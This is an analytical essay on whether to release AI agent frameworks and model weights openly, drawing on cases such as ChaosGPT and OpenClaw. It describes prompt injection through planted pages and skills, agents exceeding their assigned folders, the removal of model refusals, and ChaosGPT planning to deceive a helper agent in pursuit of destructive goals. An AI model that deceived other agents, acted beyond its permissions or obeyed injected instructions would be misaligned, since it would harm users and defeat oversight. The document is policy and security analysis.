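Most of these protections do little to stop users from misusing an agent because they exist to defend the user. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that Google regards indirect prompt injection as the main threat to agentic browsers and designed Chrome's new layers around it. BrowseSafe similarly aims to keep the agent aligned with the user's original intent. A filter on incoming pages won't catch a user's request to book fifty rooms with stolen cards, because the harmful instruction comes from the user and not from a page.

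Some of these protections would allow fraud that the user requests. Chrome's critic checks whether an action serves the user's stated goal, so it would approve entering a stolen card number as part of that request. A CaMeL-style system would write the fraudulent steps into its program and prevent web pages from interfering with them. Site permissions don't help either, because the user can grant access to whatever sites the fraud requires.

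To stop misuse, a safeguard has to judge whether an action is harmful, regardless of who wants it. Anthropic does this most thoroughly for chemical and biological weapons. It runs classifiers on requests in real time and controls who can be exempt from them. It also gathers intelligence on threats, pays outsiders to report weaknesses and prepares rapid responses to new jailbreaks. A provider could apply similar measures to agents that commit fraud or harassment, though they would also block some honest users.

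Providers can also look for patterns across many actions. One failed login looks ordinary, but a provider that sees thousands from the same customer can slow down or close that customer's account. To do this, providers must keep and examine records of what people do with their agents, which reduces the privacy of everyone who uses the service.

The websites that agents visit have their own defences. The simulated social networks in Anthropic's influence-campaign test banned suspicious accounts, limited how fast accounts could act, and required a phone number and email address for each new account. Real platforms use similar measures, which apply no matter what software the visitor uses. These measures matter most when the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because no provider can check requests or close the user's account.

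## What is handed over when an agent framework is released openly

A company that offers a browsing agent as a product controls the model, the framework and the safeguards. Someone who releases a framework openly gives control of that part to whoever downloads it, including the standing instructions, the list of tools and the rules about when the agent must ask for approval. How much control anyone else keeps depends on where the model runs.

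### Three arrangements

| | Closed product | Open framework, company's model | Open framework, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Google's auto browse | Browser Use with GPT-6 Luna | Browser Use with a model on the user's own computer |
| Who sets the goal | The user, within the provider's standing instructions | Whoever runs the framework | Whoever runs the framework |
| Who can refuse it | The model and the product's safeguards | The model and any checks the company makes on requests | The model, unless someone has retrained it |
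| Who can see it | The user and the provider | The person running the framework and the company | The person running the framework |
| Who can stop it | The user and the provider | The person running the framework, or the company by cutting off access | The person running the framework |

An open agent framework lets the user write the standing instructions as well as the request, and decide which actions need approval. In a closed product, a user who wants to book fifty rooms with stolen cards has to get the request past a system that somebody else designed. With an open framework, the same person doesn't need a trick to change the agent's goal, because the software is built to take its goal from the user.

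If the framework calls a company's model, the model may still refuse, and the company may still cut off the customer's access. BrowserART tested refusals in almost exactly this arrangement, and the models refused far less often than they did in chat.

The company that hosts the model is well placed to notice misuse, because the goal passes through its servers every time the framework requests an action from the model. But closing a user's account stops the agent only until the user connects it to another company's model, which many frameworks allow.

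Once users have downloaded a model's open weights to their own computers, nobody can cut off their access. The model may still refuse some requests, since many developers of open-weight models also use refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can weaken its refusals with further training.

Some people instead rent an open-weight model from a company that runs it on its own servers. That company can see and block requests, much as OpenAI can. The service that supplied the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in *Agents of Chaos* seems to have blocked requests on politically sensitive subjects. Requests to a downloaded copy would not have passed through that service.

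### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT, one of the first open agent frameworks, appeared in March 2023 and relied on OpenAI's models. In early April, a user posted a video of a modified copy called ChaosGPT. The user had told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023). The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* lists two more goals, spreading chaos and manipulating people.

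Auto-GPT took a name, a character and a list of goals at the start, so the user could set these goals without bypassing anything in the framework. ChaosGPT could then browse the web, read and save files, run code and consult other AI agents. It ran in continuous mode, in which the program keeps going until it marks its task complete.

ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. It also asked a second agent to research weapons, and when that agent replied that it was interested only in peace, ChaosGPT planned to deceive it. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. When Vice reported on the experiment, ChaosGPT's only outside effect had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

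The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, and Vice reports that the second agent ran on the same model. If both are right, the same model pursued the goal as the main agent and objected to it as a helper. The difference may come from the text the framework gave the model in each role. Chiang and colleagues later found that GPT-4o refused less often when the framework copied a harmful request into its standing instructions.

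Every decision ChaosGPT made required a reply from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have ended the experiment by blocking one customer. Neither Vice nor The Decoder reports that it did.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concluded that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to do anything worse. It warned that if a later system could cause severe harm, one person asking for it would be enough. If each of 250,000 users independently had a one in 100,000 chance of setting such a goal, the chance that at least one would do so is about 92%. That figure counts everyone who would type the goal, including some who, perhaps like ChaosGPT's creator, would be putting on a show.

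### OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It had several names before it became OpenClaw in January 2026. People usually give it tasks through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can run commands, change files and control a browser on their computer.

OpenClaw spread quickly. By 2 March 2026, it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, which work like public bookmarks, and users of the site had copied the project 47,700 times. Neither number measures how many people were running it. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenClaw had for weeks shown "just how reckless AI agents can get" while gaining a devoted following. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and announced that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

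The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August, with contributions from 933 people. Rudolph (2026), the foundation's community manager, writes in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that setup starts with whatever new users already have on their computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, paid access to a company's models, or models stored locally. The same program can therefore run with a company's model or with open weights. Rudolph presents this as freedom from having to trust any one AI provider. It also means that no single provider can shut OpenClaw down.

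#### What it can do by default

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access to the computer in a single loop. OpenClaw's *Security* page describes the defaults as conservative, but the two descriptions fit different sets of defaults.

OpenClaw has fairly strict limits on who can talk to the agent. A normal installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. On most chat services, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender.

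The defaults for what the agent can do are much looser. According to a fuller version of OpenClaw's security guide, the agent runs commands on the owner's machine without asking first. OpenClaw's developers defend this as a deliberate choice for someone running a personal assistant. The sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, is off by default. An agent with messaging tools can also carry information from one chat service to another unless the owner restricts it.

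These defaults help when a stranger tries to give the agent orders directly, but much less against a planted review, which the agent fetches itself. The guide acknowledges that a page or email can manipulate an agent even if only its owner can message it. It advises owners to assume this will happen and to limit the damage by sandboxing the agent and restricting its tools.

But the developers deliberately let owners switch those limits off. Google decides that a purchase in Chrome needs the user's approval, whereas OpenClaw leaves that decision to the owner. This suits an expert who wants an unusual set-up, but it makes a beginner responsible for protections they may not know about. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Version 2.0 made installation easier, but The Register, a technology news site, criticised it for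 not also making the software secure by default.

#### The security record

In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger reports that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. Its maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they published 14 and rejected 95.

Steinberger argues that the totals make OpenClaw look worse than it is, because researchers gain prestige from finding a flaw in a famous project and many reports merely observed that the agent runs commands, which is its purpose. That is a fair point about the rejected reports, but the published ones still average nearly five a day. Steinberger also accepts that real flaws remained, including ways around the sandbox and mistakes in how the software handled approvals.

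The count of published flaws also leaves out much of what matters for hijacking. OpenClaw's maintainers usually close a report about prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a technical barrier, such as the sandbox or a login. If a planted review led an agent to send out the user's address with a tool the owner had allowed, the software would have worked as designed. This is a reasonable way to sort programming errors, because no change to the framework can make the model ignore the review. But a fall in the count would not show that OpenClaw agents had become harder to hijack.

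Trail of Bits later audited the code as part of an OpenAI programme. It confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and the project has fixed all that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). In some cases, the software failed to track permissions as a request passed through several steps. The audit also showed that stopping an agent requires the software to keep checking permissions during a long task, so that withdrawing someone's access affects work already under way.

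Add-ons bring a further risk. OpenClaw users can install skills, which are folders of instructions that teach the agent a task. Anyone can share a skill through a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill that the owner installs deliberately can also change the agent's goal. Security researchers at Cisco tested a third-party skill in January 2026 and found that it sent out data without the user's knowledge. Screening skills is also difficult. ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation cases in one month, and about 460 were appeals from people whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged.

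Steinberger objects that *Agents of Chaos* tested OpenClaw agents with their guardrails disabled and without a sandbox. However, a normal installation also runs without the sandbox until the owner turns it on.

#### How companies and governments responded

Some organisations restricted OpenClaw within weeks of its rise. Meta and other AI companies restricted it in February 2026 over security fears, according to the headline of an earlier story linked in Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). On 25 February, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, published *OpenClaw* (2026), which warned the public about the software's hidden risks. In March, the Chinese government moved to keep OpenClaw out of state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing dangers such as leaked or deleted data.

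Others built on OpenClaw, and sometimes the same organisation or country did both. Several Chinese local governments announced support for businesses based on OpenClaw, and Tencent, which offers its own service, pays full-time staff to help maintain the project. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a desktop product based on it.

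Companies that run such agents themselves can provide many of the safeguards that the open release leaves to the owner. OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw with sandboxing, automatic review, separate identities for the agents and monitoring. Few people who install the software at home could build and staff all of that.

All the official restrictions apply within particular organisations. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, so a ban at a bank does not affect a copy on someone's laptop. The foundation can fix a flaw in the next version, but it can't recall existing copies or make their owners update them.

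### How capable open-weight agents are

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. Developers in China have adapted OpenClaw to work with DeepSeek, one of these model families. The gap in browsing ability may differ from the general gap, because browsing also depends on the framework and on training for web tasks. *WebGym* showed that such training can considerably improve even a small open-weight model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can attempt this, whereas the company that owns a closed model decides how customers may modify it.

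An open-weight model does not necessarily refuse less than a closed one. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 attempted the fewest harmful tasks in BrowserART when asked directly, although rewritten requests got past most of its refusals. The evidence on resistance to hijacking is less favourable, since the open-weight Qwen3 VL was one of the weaker models in the Gray Swan competition.

The models that trail by only months are also too large for most home computers. Someone who wants an agent that no company can see or stop will often have to use a much smaller model. OpenClaw's guide warns against this, because small and old models are more likely to follow injected instructions and misuse their tools. It recommends the strongest current model for any agent that can act.

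Someone who runs a model at home also takes on some technical work. A model distinguishes the user's words from a web page's partly by special markers in its input. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic clean incoming text so that a page can't forge these markers, but some software for running open-weight models does not. OpenClaw itself now removes the common markers from incoming text.

In an October experiment, the blogger Parvez Mohammed ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a small version of Qwen 3.5 and asked it to work with files outside its assigned folder. According to the summary in ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), the agent read, changed and deleted such files but refused a request to create one. OpenClaw's security check had warned that the sandbox was off. The model refused a less destructive request than the deletion it carried out, though a single informal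 test can't show how often small models behave this way.

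## The arguments for and against open release

Most of the public argument about openness in 2026 concerns model weights, and its conclusions do not always apply to agent frameworks. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and computing power, so a company that keeps its weights private withholds something few others can make. A framework is ordinary software that a small team can write, and it does nothing until somebody connects it to a model.

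For either kind of release, the harm that counts is the harm that would not have happened otherwise. A rough formula for a framework is

extra harm = *r* × *L* × *T*

where *r* is the number of harmful uses per month that happen only because the framework is available, *L* is the average loss from each, and *T* is the number of months before somebody else publishes an equivalent. Suppose a new framework leads to 50 additional frauds a month at $2,000 each. If a rival would publish something similar after three months, keeping the framework private prevents $300,000 in losses. If the rival would need three years, it prevents $3.6 million.

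### The case for restraint

The case for withholding a framework has four premises: anyone can give an agent any goal, nobody can recall released copies, agents are now capable enough for a harmful goal to matter, and nobody else would build an equivalent soon.

#### Anyone can set any goal

BrowserART is a good check on this premise because its agents ran on OpenHands, an open framework. Kumar and colleagues kept the framework's default settings and, in their main comparison, changed only the user's message. OpenHands passed every harmful task to the model, and any refusal came from the model. When asked directly, the agent running on Llama 3.1 attempted 10 of the 100 tasks, the fewest of any agent, and the one running on GPT-4o attempted 74, the most. Every agent attempted at least one task involving a fake identity and at least one involving cybercrime, and all but the one running on o1-preview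 tried to write phishing messages.

The premise is therefore true of the framework but only partly true of the agent. A framework can also weaken the model's refusals, as Chiang and colleagues found when they added parts of OpenHands to GPT-4o. The premise is closest to true when someone combines an open framework with open weights and removes the model's refusals. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that removing the refusals from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

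One objection is that closed models have the same weakness. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by training it further or by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. But a company that notices misuse of its closed model can close the user's account, while nobody can cut off a user who runs a copy of an open model on a laptop.

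#### Nobody can recall the copies

Both sides accept that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that because release is irreversible, developers should first assess the risks more thoroughly than they otherwise would, including how people could modify the model for misuse. The main statement in favour of openness, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 company signatures on the letter.

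The House chairmen add that companies can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so a later buyer may not know what to remove.

MacCarthy answers that a government could still make dangerous weights much harder to get. Most people download them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both. A ban would not remove every copy, just as gun laws do not remove every gun. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more doubtful about banning US businesses from using open weights, because the people most likely to carry out attacks are not legitimate US businesses. But Amodei is objecting to a ban on a whole category of models, while MacCarthy wants to restrict the supply of models that fail a safety test.

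Copies of a framework are as hard to recall as copies of model weights, but they lose value faster. Websites change, companies retire the models that the framework calls, and old versions keep their known flaws. A copy that depends on a company's model also stops working when the company cuts off access. The premise is therefore stronger for weights than for frameworks.

#### Agents are now capable enough to matter

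In 2023, ChaosGPT could do little more than tweet, but the evidence from 2026 is more serious. On 6 October, Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported breaches at at least seven South Korean financial institutions and called them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Eight days later, the authorities had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

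*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike said the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that autonomously tests computer systems for weaknesses. The House chairmen describe ARTEX as open source. CrowdStrike also linked the attacker to three models (DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6) and to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker therefore seems to have combined open software with commercial products. South Korea's president said that people without specialised skills can now easily use AI to hack.

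These attacks are good evidence that an open agent tool can contribute to serious harm, but weaker evidence about browsing agents, which fill in forms and send messages instead of searching networks for flaws. Poor security may also explain part of the damage, since regulators found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed. None of the accounts shows how much less a hacker with older tools would have achieved.

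#### Nobody would soon rebuild a withheld framework

This premise is the weakest of the four when applied to frameworks. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, observed in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023) that several people seem to have developed tools like Auto-GPT independently, before such tools worked well. A venture capitalist built one of them, BabyAGI, by having GPT-4 write the code.

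Withholding also works only if every capable team does it. The Center for AI Safety uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for the danger that a single person will ask a powerful agent to cause harm. The same reasoning applies to developers. If ten teams could each build a framework, and each had an independent 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one would publish is about 89% (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89).

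A polished framework is harder to reproduce than the basic loop, though. OpenClaw 2.0 had hundreds of contributors, and its easy installation attracts people who would never build an agent themselves. Withholding a polished framework might delay casual misuse, even if it hardly slowed skilled criminals.

The premise is stronger for weights, but still limited. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, Mythos Preview, an American model, had been considered too dangerous for general release. A five-month delay gives defenders useful time to repair their systems, but it doesn't protect them permanently.

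### The case for openness

Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders run and test the agents, that early failures warn the public, that a framework adds little to what people can already do with the underlying model, and that closed control concentrates power.

#### Outsiders can test what they can run

Much of the research on browsing agents supports the argument for open release. Chiang and colleagues could add the parts of OpenHands one at a time only because they had its code. Wang, Chen and colleagues could build their same-origin protection into BrowserOS for the same reason. Someone testing a closed product can see what it does but usually has to guess which component is responsible.

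Microsoft and the other signers make a similar argument about model weights. They say closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open ones let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter but not with this part. Attackers can study an open model too, and Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour them as defenders. Amodei gives the example of biology, where an attack might take little time to prepare and a defence could take years. The problem is milder for browsing agents. A researcher who finds a flaw in an open framework can repair it in an afternoon, but the repair protects only the people who install it.

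Outsiders can also learn a lot without open release, as the University of Washington and Gray Swan tests of closed products and models showed. Openness matters more for finding a problem's causes and testing fixes than for showing that the problem exists.

#### Early failures warn the public

Some people who feared advanced AI welcomed Auto-GPT in 2023. They expected users to turn models into agents eventually, whatever anyone advised. They thought it better for this to begin while the models were weak, so that people would see agents fail in small ways before anyone built a dangerous one.

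Christiano similarly argued that if companies spend billions on models and little on agents, easy improvements to agents accumulate like "dry tinder", and a later burst of spending could quickly make AI much more capable. Working on agents earlier would use up some of those improvements while the stakes are lower.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later on. A day of preparation would also be worth about twice as much later, when more people were studying powerful systems directly. If *g* is the number of days regained for each day lost, and *v* is the value of a later day relative to one now, the trade breaks even when

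*g* × *v* = 1

Christiano's central guesses of 0.5 for *g* and 2 for *v* give a product of 1. But the plausible range for *g* ran from 0 to 0.9, and *v* could be well above 2, so the product could easily be above or below 1. Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents would be good overall, but was hesitant about deliberately speeding up their development.

The calculation covers AI systems taking control from people, Christiano's main concern in the essay, but not ordinary fraud and hijacking. Christiano also expected agents to be relatively safe because they would work in steps that people could understand. This fits less well when developers train a model on whole web tasks and reward only the result, as in *WebGym*.

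A warning is also more useful if somebody can stop the agent that prompted it. OpenAI could have stopped Auto-GPT, which relied on its models, but nobody could stop an agent running on downloaded weights. The argument is therefore stronger for releasing a framework that depends on a company's model than for releasing the weights of a powerful model.

Harmless failures also do not always alarm people. ChaosGPT's two tweets may have reassured as many readers as they worried. In response to the South Korean attacks, regulators planned to make chief executives and boards more accountable, and the authorities considered relaxing network-separation rules for banks so that they could use AI in their defence. But this warning came from attacks that harmed people by exposing their records.

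#### A framework adds little to what a model already allows

How much danger a framework adds depends on what it is compared with. A model cannot open a web page without one, so a framework adds almost everything that makes an agent dangerous compared with a bare model. But many frameworks are already available, and releasing one more may add very little.

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for assessing the marginal risk of open weights by comparing them with closed models and older technologies. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. The table applies them to a case in which someone uses an open browsing-agent framework for card fraud.

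| Step | Card fraud with an open framework |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A user has an agent book hotel rooms with stolen cards on many sites |
| Assess the risk that already exists | People and simple scripts already commit card fraud, and some users can get closed agents past their refusals |
| Assess existing defences | Banks check payments, and websites limit suspicious accounts |
| Look for evidence of added risk | BrowserART showed that agents attempt fraud, but did not compare them with people or scripts |
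| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Payment checks still work, but a website may find an agent harder to distinguish from a customer than a script |
| State the uncertainty and assumptions | The result depends on the model the user connects and on which other frameworks are available |

Evidence is lacking for the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues found the same problem with open weights in 2024, when existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of misuse. They also found that people who disagreed had often examined different steps and made different assumptions. But a lack of evidence for added risk does not show that the risk is small, especially for agents, which have improved so much since then.

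Judging releases by marginal risk can also mislead when many developers do it. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by about 63% (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, prefers to judge Chinese models by their absolute capabilities as well as by how far they trail American ones. Its June report, CNAS (2026), says agents based on DeepSeek models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their US counterparts.

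That figure compares agents by the model inside them, so it concerns weights. It suggests that the choice of model can greatly affect hijacking. But StakeBench found that switching frameworks could also change an attack's success rate considerably, so framework developers can't leave the whole problem to model developers.

#### Closed control concentrates power

If a few companies control the best agents, they decide which tasks those agents perform and for whom. Microsoft and the other signers warn that this concentration would weaken competition and create a few single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues list wider distribution of decision-making power as one benefit of open models, with some caveats.

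Willison thinks the signers had reason to worry about government limits on open weights, given what had happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Losing access to a model is also a practical problem for businesses, because an agent that works with only one company's model stops working when that model becomes unavailable. An open framework that supports several models lets a business switch to another, even if all of them are closed, so this benefit doesn't require anyone to release weights.

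Open weights can also make users dependent on a model's developer. The House chairmen describe China's support for open models as a strategy to gain lasting influence over foreign users. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep using the weights it had downloaded but might lose access to better versions.

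Every side has commercial interests. Many of the letter's signers sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and The Next Web quotes a critic who attributes this to its "corporate economic strategy". These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are false.

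The companies behind OpenClaw, LangChain and Browserbase, which all make tools for agents, also signed. The letter argues only for open weights and does not discuss whether an agent should ask before spending money or who should be able to stop it.

### Positions between full release and none

Few participants in the 2026 debate want to ban open models outright. Even the House chairmen, whose report is highly critical of Chinese models, want the United States to build its own open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations also include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and requiring a list of the AI components in a product. They object mainly to the models' origin rather than their openness. CNAS (2026) similarly argued in August that the US should neither ban Chinese models nor ignore their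 risks.

#### Testing open and closed models alike

Amodei and MacCarthy both want sufficiently capable models to pass safety tests before release, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. MacCarthy criticises the US government's voluntary review programme for apparently leaving out open-weight models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks the successor should be tested at least as strictly, since more people will be able to modify it.

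Tests of an open-weight model would have to cover the modified versions people could make from it. A model that refuses every harmful request may refuse very few after retraining, so testers should also examine a version without refusals. The equivalent for an agent framework would be to test it with several models, including one that rarely refuses. Nobody in this debate has proposed such a test for frameworks, and it would be hard to require one of every programmer who publishes an agent.

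#### Safe defaults

A developer can publish a framework with its protections on by default. LayerX recommends that agents ask before reading data from a signed-in account and raise an alarm when a page claims the normal rules no longer apply, and that users start with restrictive limits on what the agent may do. LayerX wrote this advice for makers of AI browsers, but an open framework could adopt all of it.

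Safe defaults mainly protect honest users from hijacking. Someone who intends fraud will switch them off, and open code makes this easy. The defaults are still worth having because most people leave them alone, and many don't know what the settings do.

#### Staged release

A developer can give selected users access to a new system before everyone else. Anthropic does this with Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws without receiving the weights. Critics of closed control could object that Anthropic still chooses who gets access.

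Staged release works only if defenders use the time well and nobody else publishes an equivalent first. It therefore suits powerful models better than frameworks. A few weeks of private testing might still catch a framework's dangerous defaults or errors in how it handles permissions, and the delay would do little harm.

#### Open code with a company's model

Auto-GPT began as open code that used a model run by a company, and Browser Use still allows this arrangement. Researchers get most of the benefits of open code, and the company can still stop the agent.

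The arrangement works only as long as users prefer the company's model. If an open-weight model can do the same job, a user who loses access can switch to it without changing the framework, so the company has less control as the gap between open and closed models narrows. On balance, this is the most promising of these options for browsing agents, because withholding frameworks achieves little and companies can still limit what their own models do.

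### When to publish an attack

Researchers who find a way to misuse or hijack an agent face a similar decision, on a smaller scale, about whether to publish the method. Publishing it helps developers and warns users, but it also informs attackers and cannot be undone.

Kumar and colleagues published BrowserART in full. They acknowledged that it could help people produce harmful content, but argued that agent frameworks were already public and easy to use, so any determined team would "inevitably" get comparable results. They gave their findings and data to the model suppliers and framework creators before the release.

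This marginal-risk argument works well for the central finding, that agents refuse harmful requests less often than chatbots. Anyone who made such a request to an agent could have discovered this, and developers needed to know it. The argument is weaker for ready-made test material, which also saves time for people who are not especially determined to cause harm. But publishing the tasks let other researchers, including Chiang and colleagues, reuse them. Researchers could get some of the same benefit by publishing the results and sharing the riskiest material only with people they have vetted.

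ARC Evals, a group that tested AI systems for dangerous abilities, was more cautious in 2023. It described its tests of agents running on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Christiano thought the group should eventually share more, and guessed that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the downsides. But his guess was about information on what agents can do, and a working attack on a product is more directly useful to a criminal.

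#### LayerX's notice to vendors

LayerX told the vendors about its attack, which it had presented to AI browsers as a game, before publishing it. It notified Perplexity on 20 October 2025, OpenAI and three smaller companies on 30 October, and Anthropic on 26 January 2026. Mascellino reported the findings on 24 June, so most vendors had nearly eight months' notice and Anthropic had about five.

Many security researchers give vendors around 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. LayerX allowed considerably longer, but by its own account, only OpenAI had fixed the problem. LayerX therefore published an attack that still worked on other products, whose users had no fix to install.

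There was still a good case for publishing. Four of the six vendors had ignored or dismissed the report, so waiting longer would probably have achieved little with them. Publishing also allowed users to protect themselves by limiting which signed-in accounts the agent could reach. The case was weaker for Anthropic, which had tried to fix the problem and had been notified three months after the others. LayerX could have published the warning and the vendors' responses without the details of the attack. Trail of Bits took a different precaution by not naming the products it had tested.

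This disclosure process depends on vendors being willing to receive and reward reports, as Piao, Li and Woods (2025) note in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies. Prompt injection makes the process harder still, because a deadline assumes that the vendor can fix the problem. A vendor can block one version of an attack, but a reworded version may work the next day.

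A company can fix its own product before it explains what was wrong, but an open framework's developers usually have to publish the fix in its code, where attackers can read it. Anyone running an older copy is then exposed until they update.
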